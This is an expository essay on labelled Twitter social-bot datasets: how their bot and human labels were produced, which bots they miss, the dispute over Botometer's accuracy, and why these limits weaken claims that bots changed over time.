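# Labelled datasets of social bots: how the labels were made, which bots are missing, and what this does to claims that bots have changed

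## Social bots, labelled corpora and claims about change

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software, which can write posts, repeat other people's posts, follow accounts or answer messages. Some bots are openly automated and harmless, such as the Twitter accounts that publish computer-generated art or announce world holidays. Others pose as people. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes almost 1,000 automated accounts that a marketing firm ran for a candidate for mayor of Rome. The accounts had stolen photographs, invented biographies and thousands of followers. On an ordinary day they posted a few quotations and songs, but whenever the candidate posted something, they all reposted it within minutes. Fake followers are a cheaper product and do little beyond raising the buyer's follower count.

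*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the broad definition, in which any degree of automation is enough to count as a bot. Stricter definitions also require deception or harm. A well-known one describes software that interacts with humans, "trying to emulate and possibly alter" their behaviour. *Social Bots* (2017) quotes this definition and calls it slightly too tight.

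Most research on social bots concerns Twitter, since renamed X, and most of it comes from people outside the company. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014), an early review, said that nobody knew how many bots there were and that estimates varied wildly. Platforms remove large numbers of accounts that they consider inauthentic, but *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) points out that platforms keep their removal systems secret and may have a motive to misstate how common bots are. When Elon Musk was negotiating to buy Twitter, the company estimated that bots made up under five per cent of its monetisable users, and Musk put the share much higher. Outsiders had no access to the data that might have settled the dispute.

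### What a labelled corpus holds

Outsiders therefore build their own detectors. A detector is usually a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort accounts into two classes. The examples come from a labelled corpus, a published list of accounts, each marked bot or human. Researchers call these labels "ground truth", which means only that they treat them as correct. According to *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020), in most cases a real ground truth is lacking, and the labels are the judgments of people who looked through the data.

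A full record contains an identifier (the account's number on the platform), a profile, some posts and the label. The TwiBot-20 corpus (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) comes close to this. For each account, it gives 38 profile items, such as the follower count and whether Twitter had verified the owner, together with the 200 most recent posts and links to followers and accounts followed. Many corpora hold far less. For example, varol-2017 contains only identifiers and labels. Of the twelve older corpora that Feng and colleagues compared with TwiBot-20, only three included any posts. A researcher studying change who wants to know what the bots in the other nine posted in an earlier year has to download whatever is left on the platform.

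Much of the material is in the *Bot Repository*, a website for sharing annotated sets of Twitter bots run by Botometer, a public bot detector from Indiana University. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *TwiBot-22*, counted 18 datasets there. Botometer's *Datasets* page limits their use to academic research and requires users to follow Twitter's rules on redistributing its content. The Repository's copies can be incomplete. Hays and colleagues worked from the original files of two corpora, gilani-2017 and caverlee-2011, which held at least 35 per cent more accounts than the Repository's versions. Two papers can therefore both report results on "gilani-2017" when one used 3,431 accounts and the other 2,484.

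Detector builders train on some of the labelled accounts and test on others. Cresci classified 236 detectors published since 2010. Hays and colleagues found 58 papers that used at least one of the corpora they examined, 26 of them from 2020 or later. Old corpora remain in use for a long time. In *Exploring social bots* (2024), Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues built and tested their detector on corpora from 2015, 2017 and 2020. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) relies on TwiBot-22.

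Social scientists run trained detectors on unlabelled accounts, either to remove bots from a sample or to study them separately, in research on elections, false news and vaccination. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, attribute 20 per cent of the chatter about global events to bots, and find that bots use more hashtags and positive words while humans reply more. Only a detector can label enough accounts for work on that scale, but flaws in its training corpus can carry over into the description of bots. Other researchers describe bot behaviour directly from the labelled accounts, without using a detector.

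### The main corpora

A corpus's name usually combines a researcher's surname or a topic with the year of publication. The last column of the table summarises label provenance, the record of how somebody found an account and who or what labelled it.

The table's counts come from Hays and colleagues, with three exceptions. They counted only the training portion of TwiBot-20, so the table gives the full numbers from Feng and colleagues, who are also the source for their own TwiBot-22. For pan-2019, the corpus of a text-analysis competition, Hays and colleagues counted only the English training portion, so the table gives the full numbers for English and Spanish together from Rangel and Rosso's *Overview of the 7th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2019* (2019).

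| Corpus | Year | Humans | Bots | Route to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| caverlee-2011 | 2011 | 19,276 | 22,223 | Bait accounts drew in spammers; part-automatic sorting |
| yang-2013 | 2013 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Bots posted blacklisted links; humans did not |
| cresci-2015 | 2015 | 1,957 | 3,351 | Bots bought; humans hand-labelled or passed a CAPTCHA |
| cresci-2017 | 2017 | 3,474 | 10,894 | Bots bought or from spam campaigns; humans answered a question |
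| gilani-2017 | 2017 | 1,939 | 1,492 | Sample of Twitter's live stream, hand-labelled |
| midterm-2018 | 2018 | 8,092 | 42,446 | Users of US election hashtags, labelled by the researchers |
| stock-2018 | 2018 | 6,174 | 7,102 | Heavy posters about shares, labelled by the researchers |
| rtbust-2019 | 2019 | 340 | 353 | Reposters of Italian tweets, hand-labelled |
| feedback-2019 | 2019 | 380 | 139 | Accounts that Botometer's users reported as misjudged |
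| pan-2019 | 2019 | 5,780 | 5,780 | Older corpora plus new searches; two annotators agreed |
| TwiBot-20 | 2020 | 5,237 | 6,589 | Network crawl; paid crowdworkers, with further checks |
| TwiBot-22 | 2022 | 860,057 | 139,943 | Experts labelled 1,000; algorithms labelled the rest |

Bots make up 84 per cent of midterm-2018 and 9 per cent of yang-2013. These proportions result from what each team set out to collect and how, and are not estimates of how common bots were on Twitter. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* cites a range of 9 to 15 per cent of Twitter users for 2017.

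Dates need similar care, because the accounts are older than the publications. The published average creation year for accounts in each part of cresci-2017 ranges from 2009 to 2014. Cresci and colleagues (2023) advise treating a corpus's publication date as a generous upper limit on how recent its accounts are. A study that dated all the bots in cresci-2017 to 2017 would be several years off.

A coverage gap is a kind of bot, language, platform or period that a corpus does not contain. Every corpus in the table has one, because all of them come from Twitter, and most have narrower gaps as well. Midterm-2018 contains only accounts that discussed one American election, so, as the TwiBot-20 team observed, researchers cannot use it to test whether a detector recognises bots outside politics. Collection has continued since TwiBot-22, and *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?*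 (2025) presents a corpus of 65,749 bots and 345,886 genuine accounts, labelled by an automatic annotator.

Some of the datasets in the table share accounts, so they are not twelve independent samples. Hays and colleagues distinguish component corpora, which hold accounts of one class from one collection effort, from composite corpora, which pool several components. Cresci-2017 is a composite of nine components. One is a set of 3,351 fake followers that Cresci's team bought from three online shops in April 2013, and the same purchase supplied the entire bot class of cresci-2015. Another is a set of 1,000 spammers that Chao Yang's team had used to train a detector, and it overlaps with yang-2013.

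Pan-2019 reuses some of the same sources. Rangel and Rosso took bots from the collections behind caverlee-2011, varol-2017 and the Cresci corpora, kept those that were still on Twitter, and added new ones by searching for phrases such as "I'm a bot". The human accounts came from earlier rounds of the competition. Hays and colleagues describe pan-2019 as containing all the components of the older sets, which is more than the organisers' account supports. People outside universities pool datasets too. *Profils d'utilisateurs Twitter*, a file on the French government's open-data site, merges many of the Repository's sets to train one detector.

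Corpora can appear to agree because they share accounts. A detector trained on cresci-2017 and tested on cresci-2015 is tested partly on accounts from its training data. When Hays and colleagues trained detectors on all the corpora but one and tested them on the one left out, the results were good for cresci-2015 and cresci-2017 but close to guesswork for most of the others. They give shared data and similar collection methods as possible explanations. Similarly, a trend found in two corpora may come from one group of accounts counted twice.

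### From corpora to claims about change

A longitudinal finding is a claim about how bots changed over time, not how they differ from humans at one time. The most familiar one in this field is that bots came in successive waves. In Cresci's account, bots until about 2011 were crude accounts with few connections and obvious signs of automation. A second wave had fuller profiles and more followers. A third wave, which spread from 2016, used stolen names and pictures and posted only an occasional malicious message among many neutral ones.

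Alzahrani, Beale and Hendley (2025), in *Bots Don't Sit Still*, conclude that promotional bots adapt their behaviour over time. They took 2,615 promotional Twitter bots from ten existing datasets, downloaded 2.8 million of the bots' posts and tracked ten features of the posts from 2009 to 2020. Nine of the ten increased, including links, hashtags, emojis and duplicated text. However, six of the datasets are components of cresci-2017, and these supply 2,301 of the accounts, or 88 per cent. The reported changes therefore largely describe accounts that one Italian research group assembled for a 2017 paper.

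That might still be good evidence. Whether it is depends on the steps between the data and the conclusion. The data are posts by labelled accounts, in which some quantity is higher in later years than in earlier ones. The conclusion is that bots changed. To get from one to the other, a researcher needs four premises:

1. Validity: the labelled accounts are bots.
2. Coverage: the labelled accounts stand for the bots of their period, including those that nobody caught.
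3. Preservation: the record of what the accounts did is complete, for the early years as well as the late ones.
4. Attribution: the measured change belongs to the bots, and neither the platform nor the measuring tool produced it.

Which premises a researcher needs depends on the claim. The claim that a particular 2,615 accounts posted more links in 2016 than in 2010 is only about those accounts, so it doesn't depend on coverage and hardly depends on validity, but it does require the posts from 2010 to have survived. The claim that promotional bots learned to post more links requires all four premises, and good evidence for one does not support the others. For example, even if every label in a corpus is right and every post has survived, the platform may have made attaching pictures easier halfway through the period. Bots and humans would then probably both attach more pictures, and a researcher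 who looked only at the bots could not tell this change from adaptation.

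## What annotators count as a bot

The validity premise, that the labelled accounts are bots, can be true under one definition of a bot and false under another. The corpora share no single definition. Their labels are based on four criteria, alone or in combination: automation, imitation of a human, harmful intent and type of activity.

### Four criteria

Ng and Carley collected 18 academic definitions of a bot dating from 2016 to 2024, and all of them include automation. Only five mention imitating people, and only two use the word "malicious". Ng and Carley leave purpose out of their own definition because the same program can serve good or bad ends.

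Researchers who define bots by automation disagree about how much of it makes an account a bot. Cresci and colleagues accept any degree, whereas Emilio Ferrara, one of Botometer's developers, requires an account to be "predominantly controlled by software". Cresci used a stricter definition than either in First Draft's 2019 article *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'*, where he described bots as accounts running purely on code and classed accounts with some human involvement separately, as cyborgs. The definition he and his colleagues now use counts those cyborgs as bots.

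Fewer accounts count as bots if a bot has to imitate humans. Keller and Klinger (2019), in *Social bots in election campaigns*, say that bots "mimic and potentially manipulate humans". This criterion clearly covers the Rome candidate's accounts in cresci-2017 but not some of the bots in pan-2019, which announced themselves as bots.

Other researchers look for harm. The blacklisted links in yang-2013 show that somebody acted maliciously, but not whether a program or a person posted them. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) uses a strict definition, under which a bot must be automated, appear human and try to steer discussion or promote something.

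Activity criteria classify an account by what it does. The caverlee-2011 dataset was built to collect "content polluters", meaning spammers and spreaders of malware. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that its creators did not claim these accounts were automated. The fake followers in cresci-2015 count as bots because a shop sold them as followers.

Posting rate is another activity criterion. Oxford researchers studying the 2016 US election treated accounts as highly automated if they posted at least 50 times a day with election hashtags. Kreil (2019) applied a version of this rule to 306,954 verified accounts, whose owners had proved their identity to Twitter. Of these, 4,475 (1.46 per cent) averaged 50 posts a day over nine days, compared with the 0.11 per cent the Oxford team had found among users of election hashtags. Kreil concluded that the rule was broken, but the two figures aren't quite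 comparable, because he counted every tweet and the Oxford team counted only those with certain hashtags. Verified accounts may also be automated, as when a news outlet posts through software. Still, a person can post 50 times a day, so the rate alone doesn't prove that software did the posting.

Repetitive posts can mislead too. In 2019 several hundred Facebook users at a time left the same words of praise under Boris Johnson's posts, some with what looked like a broken line of code. According to First Draft, a sociologist thought the accounts were most likely bots, but the BBC found real people who had posted the comments, some of whom had added the code as a joke.

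### Five hard cases

The table applies each criterion on its own. For activity it uses the rule of 50 posts a day, on any subject.

| Account | Any automation | Imitation of a human | Harmful intent | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News agency's automatic headline feed | Bot | Not a bot | Not a bot | Bot if it posts enough |
| Politician's account run by staff with scheduling software | Bot if scheduling counts | Disputed | Not a bot, normally | Usually not a bot |
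| Person who cross-posts through an app | Bot if the app posts by itself | Not a bot | Not a bot | Usually not a bot |
| Cyborg | Bot | Bot if it hides the software | Depends on the owner's aim | Depends on the rate |
| Account suspended before anyone checked it | Unknown | Unknown | Suspected | Unknown unless someone saved the posts |

The criteria disagree most clearly about accounts that post news headlines. In January 2021 Botometer gave @Reuters a score in the bot range, and Gallwitz and Kreil present this as a mistake. Under the broad definition, the result is correct if software posts the headlines. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) leave open whether the accounts of organisations such as the BBC, which may post automatically with occasional human oversight, are bots or cyborgs.

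A draft of Germany's State Media Treaty would have required a notice on posts that a politician's staff write and a program publishes at a set time under the politician's name and photo. The draft covered automated posts from accounts that appear to belong to a person, including posts prepared in advance. Kreil asks whether scheduling a single tweet would therefore make him a social bot, and under the draft's wording it would.

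Whether a cross-posting account counts as a bot depends largely on whether a person chooses each post. One account that Gallwitz and Kreil examined belonged to a local branch of Germany's conservative party. The account's operator often shared posts from Facebook and Instagram by pressing "Tweet" there, so software transferred the posts but a person chose each one. An account that uses an app to copy every new picture to Twitter automatically is closer to a bot, though the two kinds of account can look alike from outside.

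Cyborgs are hard to label because nobody has fixed how much automation makes a person's account a bot. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe volunteers who let a program post from their real profiles during the 2017 British election. The volunteers presumably held the views it posted. Paid workers who like and share political messages by hand do a bot's job without software, so a criterion based on automation excludes them, but one based on harm may include them.

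When Twitter suspends an account, that is some evidence that the account broke a rule, but people break rules too. An annotator who sees only a suspension notice should answer "unknown", but a corpus with only "bot" and "human" labels doesn't allow that answer.

### The dispute over Botometer's bots

These differences explain part of a long dispute that began with an election study. Keller and Klinger ran Botometer on the Twitter followers of seven German parties and counted every account that scored above 76 per cent as a bot. By this measure, bots rose from 7.1 per cent of 638,674 followers before the 2017 campaign to 9.9 per cent of 838,026 (about 83,000 accounts) during it. The comparison spans months rather than years. The paper named no accounts, but Keller sent four examples when the critics asked. Gallwitz and Kreil wrote in *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, a 2019 opinion piece, that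 all four belonged to German businesses and none appeared to be automated.

In May 2019 Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure on 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once, and 270,572 of them (51.8 per cent) scored above the same cut-off. They sorted these accounts by score, took every 2,500th and examined the resulting 109 by hand, looking at the posts, their timing, the apps that sent them and the exchanges with other users. They found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 accounts had posted only once. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never received a reply. Gallwitz and Kreil also found that any new account with a single tweet got a bot score close to the maximum.

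They then sampled 132 accounts from another team's list of 197,971 that Botometer had flagged in a study of vaccine tweets. They set aside 11 deleted accounts and judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be human, including several paediatricians and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five used some automation, but none used it to spread criticism of vaccines. One was the feed of a Dutch website for science jobs, and another reposted anything tagged #GreenEnergy.

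Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two teams that had checked Botometer's results. One found no bots among 500 accounts, 29 of which Botometer had flagged. The other found one automated account among 68 that Botometer had flagged. Across all four checks, reviewers accepted six of the 327 flagged accounts as automated.

The critics drew very broad conclusions from this. They wrote that studies based on Botometer had investigated only false positives (people the tool had wrongly flagged as bots), and that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. In the talk *The Rise and Fall of "Social Bot" Research*, Gallwitz (2021) accused researchers of withholding raw data to hide the failure of their methods.

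Cresci and colleagues, two of whom helped develop Botometer, reply that Gallwitz and Kreil shifted their criteria from case to case, and give newswires, suspended accounts and cross-posting as examples. In a March 2025 version of their paper, they also objected that Gallwitz and Kreil had inspected only 0.04 per cent of the flagged party followers.

They are right about the shifting criteria. Gallwitz and Kreil count it as an error when Botometer rates @Reuters as a bot. In the same paper, they count it as an error when Botometer rates accounts from Botwiki, a catalogue of mostly harmless bots, as human, which happened with 60.7 per cent of them. Harmless automation makes an account a bot in the second test but not in the first. This makes no difference for most of the accounts they examined, such as that of the woman who wrote to Microsoft, who is human on any criterion. It matters for the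 five automated accounts in the vaccine sample. About 4 per cent of that list, or some 8,000 accounts, were bots if any automation is enough, but the sample contained none if a bot must be malicious.

The complaint about suspended accounts doesn't apply to the vaccine sample, because the critics removed the 11 missing accounts rather than counting them as human. Their estimate that about 190,000 accounts on the full list were human does assume that the missing accounts resembled the surviving ones, and bots may well disappear more often than people. But even if all 11 had been bots, the human share of the sample would have fallen only from 96 to 88 per cent.

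The objection that the sample was only a tiny share of the flagged followers is weak, because a sample's precision depends on how many accounts it contains and hardly at all on how many it was drawn from. Finding no bots in 109 accounts means, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 3 per cent of the flagged followers were bots. If Keller and Klinger's 83,000 bots had still been there in 2019 and Botometer had flagged them again, the sample should have contained about 33 of them.

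Even so, the sample cannot support the critics' best guess that no bots followed the parties. Three per cent of 270,572 is about 8,000 accounts. The critics also never had the list from 2017, so they would have missed any bots that Twitter had since removed. The jump from 9.9 to 51.8 per cent is more damaging to Keller and Klinger. If the same cut-off can give a fivefold increase in 20 months, with no sign that the followers had changed much, we can learn very little from a rise of 2.8 points during a campaign.

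Gallwitz and Kreil also object on theoretical grounds to estimating the share of bots by counting flagged accounts. An ideal detector flags an account with features x when

p(Bot) · p(x | Bot) > (1 − p(Bot)) · p(x | Human).

Here p(Bot) is the share of bots expected in advance, and the other two terms are how common such features are among bots and among humans. A cut-off therefore depends on a guess at the number the researchers want to measure. The errors can be large. If a detector catches 90 per cent of bots and wrongly flags 5 per cent of humans, then among 100,000 accounts with 1,000 bots, it will flag 900 bots and 4,950 people. The researchers will report almost 6 per cent bots when the true share is 1 per cent, and 85 per cent of the accounts they count as bots will be people.

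This rules out using raw counts, but a team that checks random samples of both flagged and unflagged accounts can correct for the errors. The two sides propose similar remedies. Cresci and colleagues recommend checking part of any detector's output by hand and publishing the accounts with their scores, and Gallwitz and Kreil want readers to ignore claims that come without a list of accounts.

The Rome accounts are enough to refute the suggestion that malicious social bots may not exist. Cresci and colleagues add that some platforms have used academic detectors to remove malicious accounts, and that the accounts platforms removed have sometimes matched earlier research findings. None of this shows that a particular count made with Botometer is accurate.

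The dispute settles less about the validity of the corpora than its tone suggests. The critics' figures cover accounts that Botometer flagged, but most of the labels in the older corpora were made in other ways. Gallwitz and Kreil do name doubtful groups among the labelled accounts, including the content polluters and accounts marked as bots for joining "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to gain followers. But they give no error rate for any corpus.

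### Scores instead of two classes

Cresci and colleagues favour graded scores over a choice between "bot" and "human", mainly because of cyborgs, accounts that are only partly automated. If software sends 30 of an account's 100 posts, neither label is accurate. With two classes, the number of bots also depends on where the researcher draws the line. In the critics' data on German party followers, the usual cut-off of 50 per cent classified 67 per cent of the accounts as bots, while Keller and Klinger's stricter cut-off classified 51.8 per cent as bots from the same scores.

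Botometer consists of many decision trees, small sets of yes-or-no rules that each vote on whether an account is a bot. In early versions, the score was the fraction of trees that voted "bot". *Social Bots* reports that users commonly mistook this for the probability that the account was automated, so the developers changed the display to a scale from zero to five. The score doesn't measure the share of automated posts either. A study by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard (2020), found that scores vary over time, so even a very cautious cut-off misclassifies some people as bots and some bots as people.

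Annotators could avoid part of this problem by recording each criterion separately. Gorwa and Guilbeault suggest asking how a bot works, what it can do and what people use it for. An annotator could note roughly how much of an account's output comes from software, whether this is disclosed, and what the posts are for. A headline feed would then score high on automation and zero on deception, and later researchers could apply whichever definition they needed instead of having to accept the annotator's.

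### A label that changed its meaning

Datasets have used different criteria for the label "bot". In caverlee-2011 the label meant polluting behaviour, and in cresci-2015 it meant a purchased service. Cresci-2017 added social spambots, which imitate ordinary people, and TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 included many kinds of bots.

The social spambots in cresci-2017 are more talkative and more like people than the fake followers in cresci-2015, but this difference does not by itself show that bots changed, because the two datasets cover different kinds of account. Researchers may have changed targets because the bots had changed, which would fit the successive waves that Cresci describes, and this is probably true in part. But the datasets would look much the same if both kinds of account had existed all along and researchers had turned from one to the other. A fairer comparison would use the same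 criterion for both periods and compare fake followers on sale in 2013 with fake followers on sale several years later.

What a detector counts as a bot depends on the labels in its training data. *Social Bots* lists caverlee-2011 among the training data for the first three versions of Botometer but not for the fourth, so what the tool counted as a bot changed between versions. Gallwitz and Kreil report that Botometer classified 47 per cent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018, but only 0.4 per cent in May 2019. They suspect that the developers had meanwhile added the politicians to the training data as examples of humans.

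## Labels that come from how the account was found

For many of the older corpora, researchers searched where they expected to find bots and not people, then labelled the accounts by how they found them, without assessing each one individually. They labelled an account a polluter if it followed a decoy, and a fake follower if it came from a paid order for followers. This takes little effort and does not depend on annotators' judgment, but each search finds only accounts that do a particular thing.

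### Decoys

The bots in caverlee-2011 are accounts that approached decoy accounts, known as honeypots. Lee, Eoff and Caverlee ran 60 honeypots on Twitter from 30 December 2009 to 2 August 2010, as described in *Seven Months with the Devils* (2011) and, in more detail, in Lee's dissertation, *Combating Threats to the Quality of Information in Social Systems* (2013). The honeypots posted random messages and did nothing else that an ordinary user does. Lee reasoned that a legitimate user would have no cause to follow or message such an account, and that this method should mislabel accounts no more often than labelling by hand.

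Lee reports that the decoys attracted 36,043 users, that 5,773 of these (24 per cent) followed more than one decoy, and that 23,869 remained after those 5,773 were removed. But subtracting 5,773 from 36,043 leaves 30,270. The figures fit if 36,043 is the number of contacts and 23,869 the number of different accounts, because 5,773 is 24 per cent of 23,869.

Twitter later suspended 5,562 of the 23,869, on average 18 days after they approached a decoy. To find out what the other 18,307 were, Lee used an algorithm that groups accounts with similar features. It produced nine clusters, and Lee inspected mainly the large ones. Some accounts posted nearly the same text repeatedly. Others did this while inserting strangers' usernames, so that the strangers would see the posts. Promoters of marketing schemes mixed greetings with their advertisements, and "friend infiltrators" collected followers who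 followed them back out of courtesy, then began to spam. Lee found many polluters in the clusters, but nobody checked the accounts one by one.

Lee then dropped the accounts that Twitter had suspended within about two hours, because Twitter could already deal with those. That left 22,223 accounts, 82 per cent of which Twitter had not suspended. For these accounts, the label depends on their having approached a decoy and on what Lee saw in the clusters.

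This method selects accounts that follow strangers in bulk and survive for at least a few hours. The polluters followed 2,212 accounts on average, against 327 for the comparison group, but the way Lee had found them made a large gap almost certain. Their use of links is better evidence, because the decoys did not select for links. They posted 0.65 links per tweet, against 0.21 for the comparison group. But people who follow thousands of strangers usually have something to sell, so this figure applies to aggressive promoters and is weak evidence about other bots, such as a weather bot that waits for others to follow it.

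Lee also did not test whether software ran the accounts. In an earlier trial, Lee trained a classifier on accounts caught by decoys and applied it to three samples of 1,000 Twitter users. It flagged about 20 in each, and only about a fifth of the flagged accounts were bots that posted through Twitter's interface for programs. Later authors have been less careful with the label. Kai-Cheng Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) write in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* that the 2011 study found thousands of social bots and that later analysis confirmed this, but the analysis confirmed only that many of the accounts were polluters.

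### Malicious links

The bots in yang-2013 posted links that could harm whoever clicked on them. For *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, Chao Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2013) crawled Twitter in rounds. Each round began with 20 random accounts from the public timeline and added all their followers and everyone they followed. The team collected 485,721 accounts and the 40 latest posts of each.

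They looked up the links in Google Safe Browsing, a public blacklist, and also opened them in a browser on a virtual computer, counting a link as malicious if the visit changed files, processes or system settings. The blacklist check found 3,051 accounts with at least one malicious link, and the browser test found 9,634. Hays and colleagues describe the corpus as accounts that tweeted links from public blacklists. That description omits the browser test, which found more of the accounts.

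The team considered an account for the spammer label only if more than 10 per cent of its posts contained malicious links, and 2,933 accounts met this threshold. They then spent several days reading those accounts' posts and kept 2,060 as spammers, 1,000 of which are in the released corpus. They took their normal accounts from those that had posted no malicious links. At least 7,500 accounts had posted a malicious link but failed one of the later tests, so they belong to neither class. Leaving out these intermediate cases makes the two classes look further apart than they were on Twitter.

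The team excluded advertisers who posted nothing malicious. But they relaxed this rule when they tried their detector on 3,500 new accounts whose links they had not analysed. The detector flagged 70. The team judged 37 to be spammers and 25 to be suspicious advertisers, and counted both groups as successes, which gave a success rate of 88.6 per cent. Counting only the 37 spammers gives 53 per cent.

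The year in the corpus's name is misleading. A short version of the study appeared at a conference in 2011, so the crawl probably took place by then. The 1,000 spammers had joined Twitter in 2009 on average.

Spammers were included in the corpus only if they had posted malicious links, so it can't be used to show that bots post many links. Yet when Chao Yang's team ranked their features by how well each separated spammers from other accounts, the top two on one of three measures were both about links.

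### Bought followers

Cresci's team used ordinary web searches to find the three shops that sold it the fake followers in cresci-2015. *Fame for sale* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team ordered 1,000 followers from each shop in April 2013, for $19, $14 and $13. Two shops delivered more than 1,000 accounts (1,169 and 1,337). Twitter suspended 155 of the third shop's accounts before the team could download them, leaving 845.

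A great advantage of buying fake followers is that the researchers don't choose the accounts. They haven't selected them for posting little or for having an empty profile, so if the accounts do post little, that is a real finding about what the shops sold. It may not be true of fake followers in general. The accounts from the three shops had posted about 20, 44 and 135 tweets each on average, so a team that bought from only one shop could have got an average nearly seven times as high as a team that bought from another. Cresci and colleagues call their set illustrative and say that it represents what was easy to find on the web at the time.

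Bought followers may not all be bots. Chao Yang's team describe services that use existing customers' accounts to follow new customers, so a bought follower may be the account of a person who wanted followers too. *Fame for sale* treats the purchase itself as proof that an account is fake.

Vendor-purchased-2019 contains 1,088 fake followers that Botometer's developers bought from several companies. This dataset, too, is probably older than the year in its name, because Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues list it in the training data for the version of Botometer that they launched in May 2018. The two purchases come close to the fairer comparison of fake followers sold in different years, but the companies selling them already differed so much in 2013 that a difference between the two sets might only mean that the buyers used different companies.

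### Known campaigns

In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci and colleagues pooled the fake followers with seven other groups of bots to make cresci-2017. The table gives the size of each group and the average year its accounts joined Twitter.

| Group in cresci-2017 | Accounts | Posts | Posts per account | Average year of joining | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposters of a candidate in Rome | 991 | 1,610,176 | 1,625 | 2012 | From 2014 campaign |
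| Promoters of the Talnts app | 3,457 | 428,542 | 124 | 2014 | By January 2017 |
| Advertisers of Amazon products | 464 | 1,418,626 | 3,057 | 2011 | By January 2017 |
| Chao Yang's spammers | 1,000 | 145,094 | 145 | 2009 | Probably by 2011 |
| Posters of scam links | 100 | 74,957 | 750 | 2014 | By January 2017 |
| Job advertisers, first group | 433 | 5,794,931 | 13,383 | 2013 | By January 2017 |
| Job advertisers, second group | 1,128 | 133,311 | 118 | 2009 | By January 2017 |
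| Fake followers | 3,351 | 196,027 | 58 | 2012 | April 2013 |
| Humans | 3,474 | 8,377,522 | 2,411 | 2011 | By January 2017 |

Cresci's team date only the purchase and the Rome campaign. They put the campaign in 2014, although Rome elected its mayors in 2013 and 2016. They must have collected the other groups by January 2017, when the paper appeared online. The dates when the accounts joined narrow the range a little. The Talnts promoters, for instance, had joined in 2014 on average, so the team cannot have collected them all before that year.

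To build the first three groups in the table, the team collected everyone who had reposted the Rome candidate, everyone who had used the hashtag #TALNTS, and everyone who had posted certain suspicious Amazon links. They then checked the accounts by hand and certified 50 per cent of the reposters, 94.5 per cent of the hashtag's users and 89 per cent of the Amazon advertisers as bots. If they had labelled every reposter a bot, about half of those labels would have gone to accounts that they did not certify.

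Annotators normally judge one account at a time, but for this check Cresci and colleagues compared every account with all the others and looked for shared behaviour. This is a sensible way to find bots that look genuine individually. But because the check selected for shared behaviour, the certified bots resemble one another, and it could have missed an automated account with habits of its own. These three groups are therefore not evidence that bots act in concert.

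Of the remaining groups, the 100 scammers mentioned other users in posts that promised a cash prize and contained a malicious link. The job advertisers repeatedly posted vacancies, and the 2017 paper gives no further detail on how the team found them.

The eight groups add up to 10,924 bots, 30 more than the 10,894 that other papers usually report. The small number of sources matters much more than this difference. Apart from Chao Yang's spammers, the bots came from three campaigns, two groups of job advertisers, one group of scammers and three shops. A marketing firm that sets up 991 accounts makes one set of decisions about how they behave, so its accounts are closer to one observation than to 991.

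The posts are even more concentrated. The first group of job advertisers, with 433 accounts, makes up 4 per cent of the bots but produced 59 per cent of the bots' posts. If a researcher pools all the posts and calculates the share with some feature, the result will largely describe this group.

### Bots that someone exposed

Researchers found some groups of bots because the owners had declared them or an outsider had published a list. Kai-Cheng Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, built botwiki-2019 from Botwiki, an online catalogue of self-identified bots. They removed inactive accounts and accounts on other platforms, which left 698. These are probably the most reliable bot labels, at least if automation is the criterion. But the method excludes every bot that pretends to be a person, as well as any bot whose owner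 had abandoned it before 2019.

Political-bots-2019 has 62 accounts, which Josh Russell identified and listed on Twitter. *Arming the public* attributes all of them to a single operator, whom Twitter has since suspended. Hays and colleagues add that the operator used them to amplify right-wing influence in the United States. The accounts may be good examples of what one person did before January 2019, when *Arming the public* appeared, but they cannot show what political bots were usually like.

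Pronbots-2019 is far larger, but it too comes from a single discovery. According to the news site Threatpost, Andy Patel of the security company F-Secure searched Twitter for specific automated patterns in March 2018 and found just over 22,000 bots promoting a service called "Dirty Tinder". Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues added 21,963 of them to Botometer's training data. These bots had realistic profiles and very few posts.

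In a follow-up post, F-Secure's *pr0nbots2 revenge of the pr0nbots*, Patel reports that another researcher soon pointed out a handful of similar accounts with the link in a pinned tweet, which stays at the top of a profile. The original bots had put the link in the account's description. Anyone who searched only descriptions would have missed the new accounts and might have concluded that the bots had gone. Researchers who count only links in posts would miss the original bots' main advertisement.

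### Where the humans came from

Most claims about bots compare them with humans, so the method of finding the humans matters just as much. For caverlee-2011, Lee drew 19,297 random Twitter accounts, watched them for three months, removed the 21 that were suspended or no longer active, and labelled the other 19,276 as legitimate. If only 5 per cent of random accounts had been bots, the sample would have started with about 965, and nearly all of them would now be in the human class. Lee acknowledges that some polluters may remain and argues that they could only make the classifier look worse than it is. That may hold for the classifier's accuracy, but a researcher who uses the human class to study how humans behave would still be including an unknown number of bots.

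In yang-2013, "human" means that the team found no malicious link in the account's recent posts. An automatic headline feed or a bot that advertised lawful products would count as human. The corpus compares malicious accounts with all others, and its "human" label is no evidence that a person was posting.

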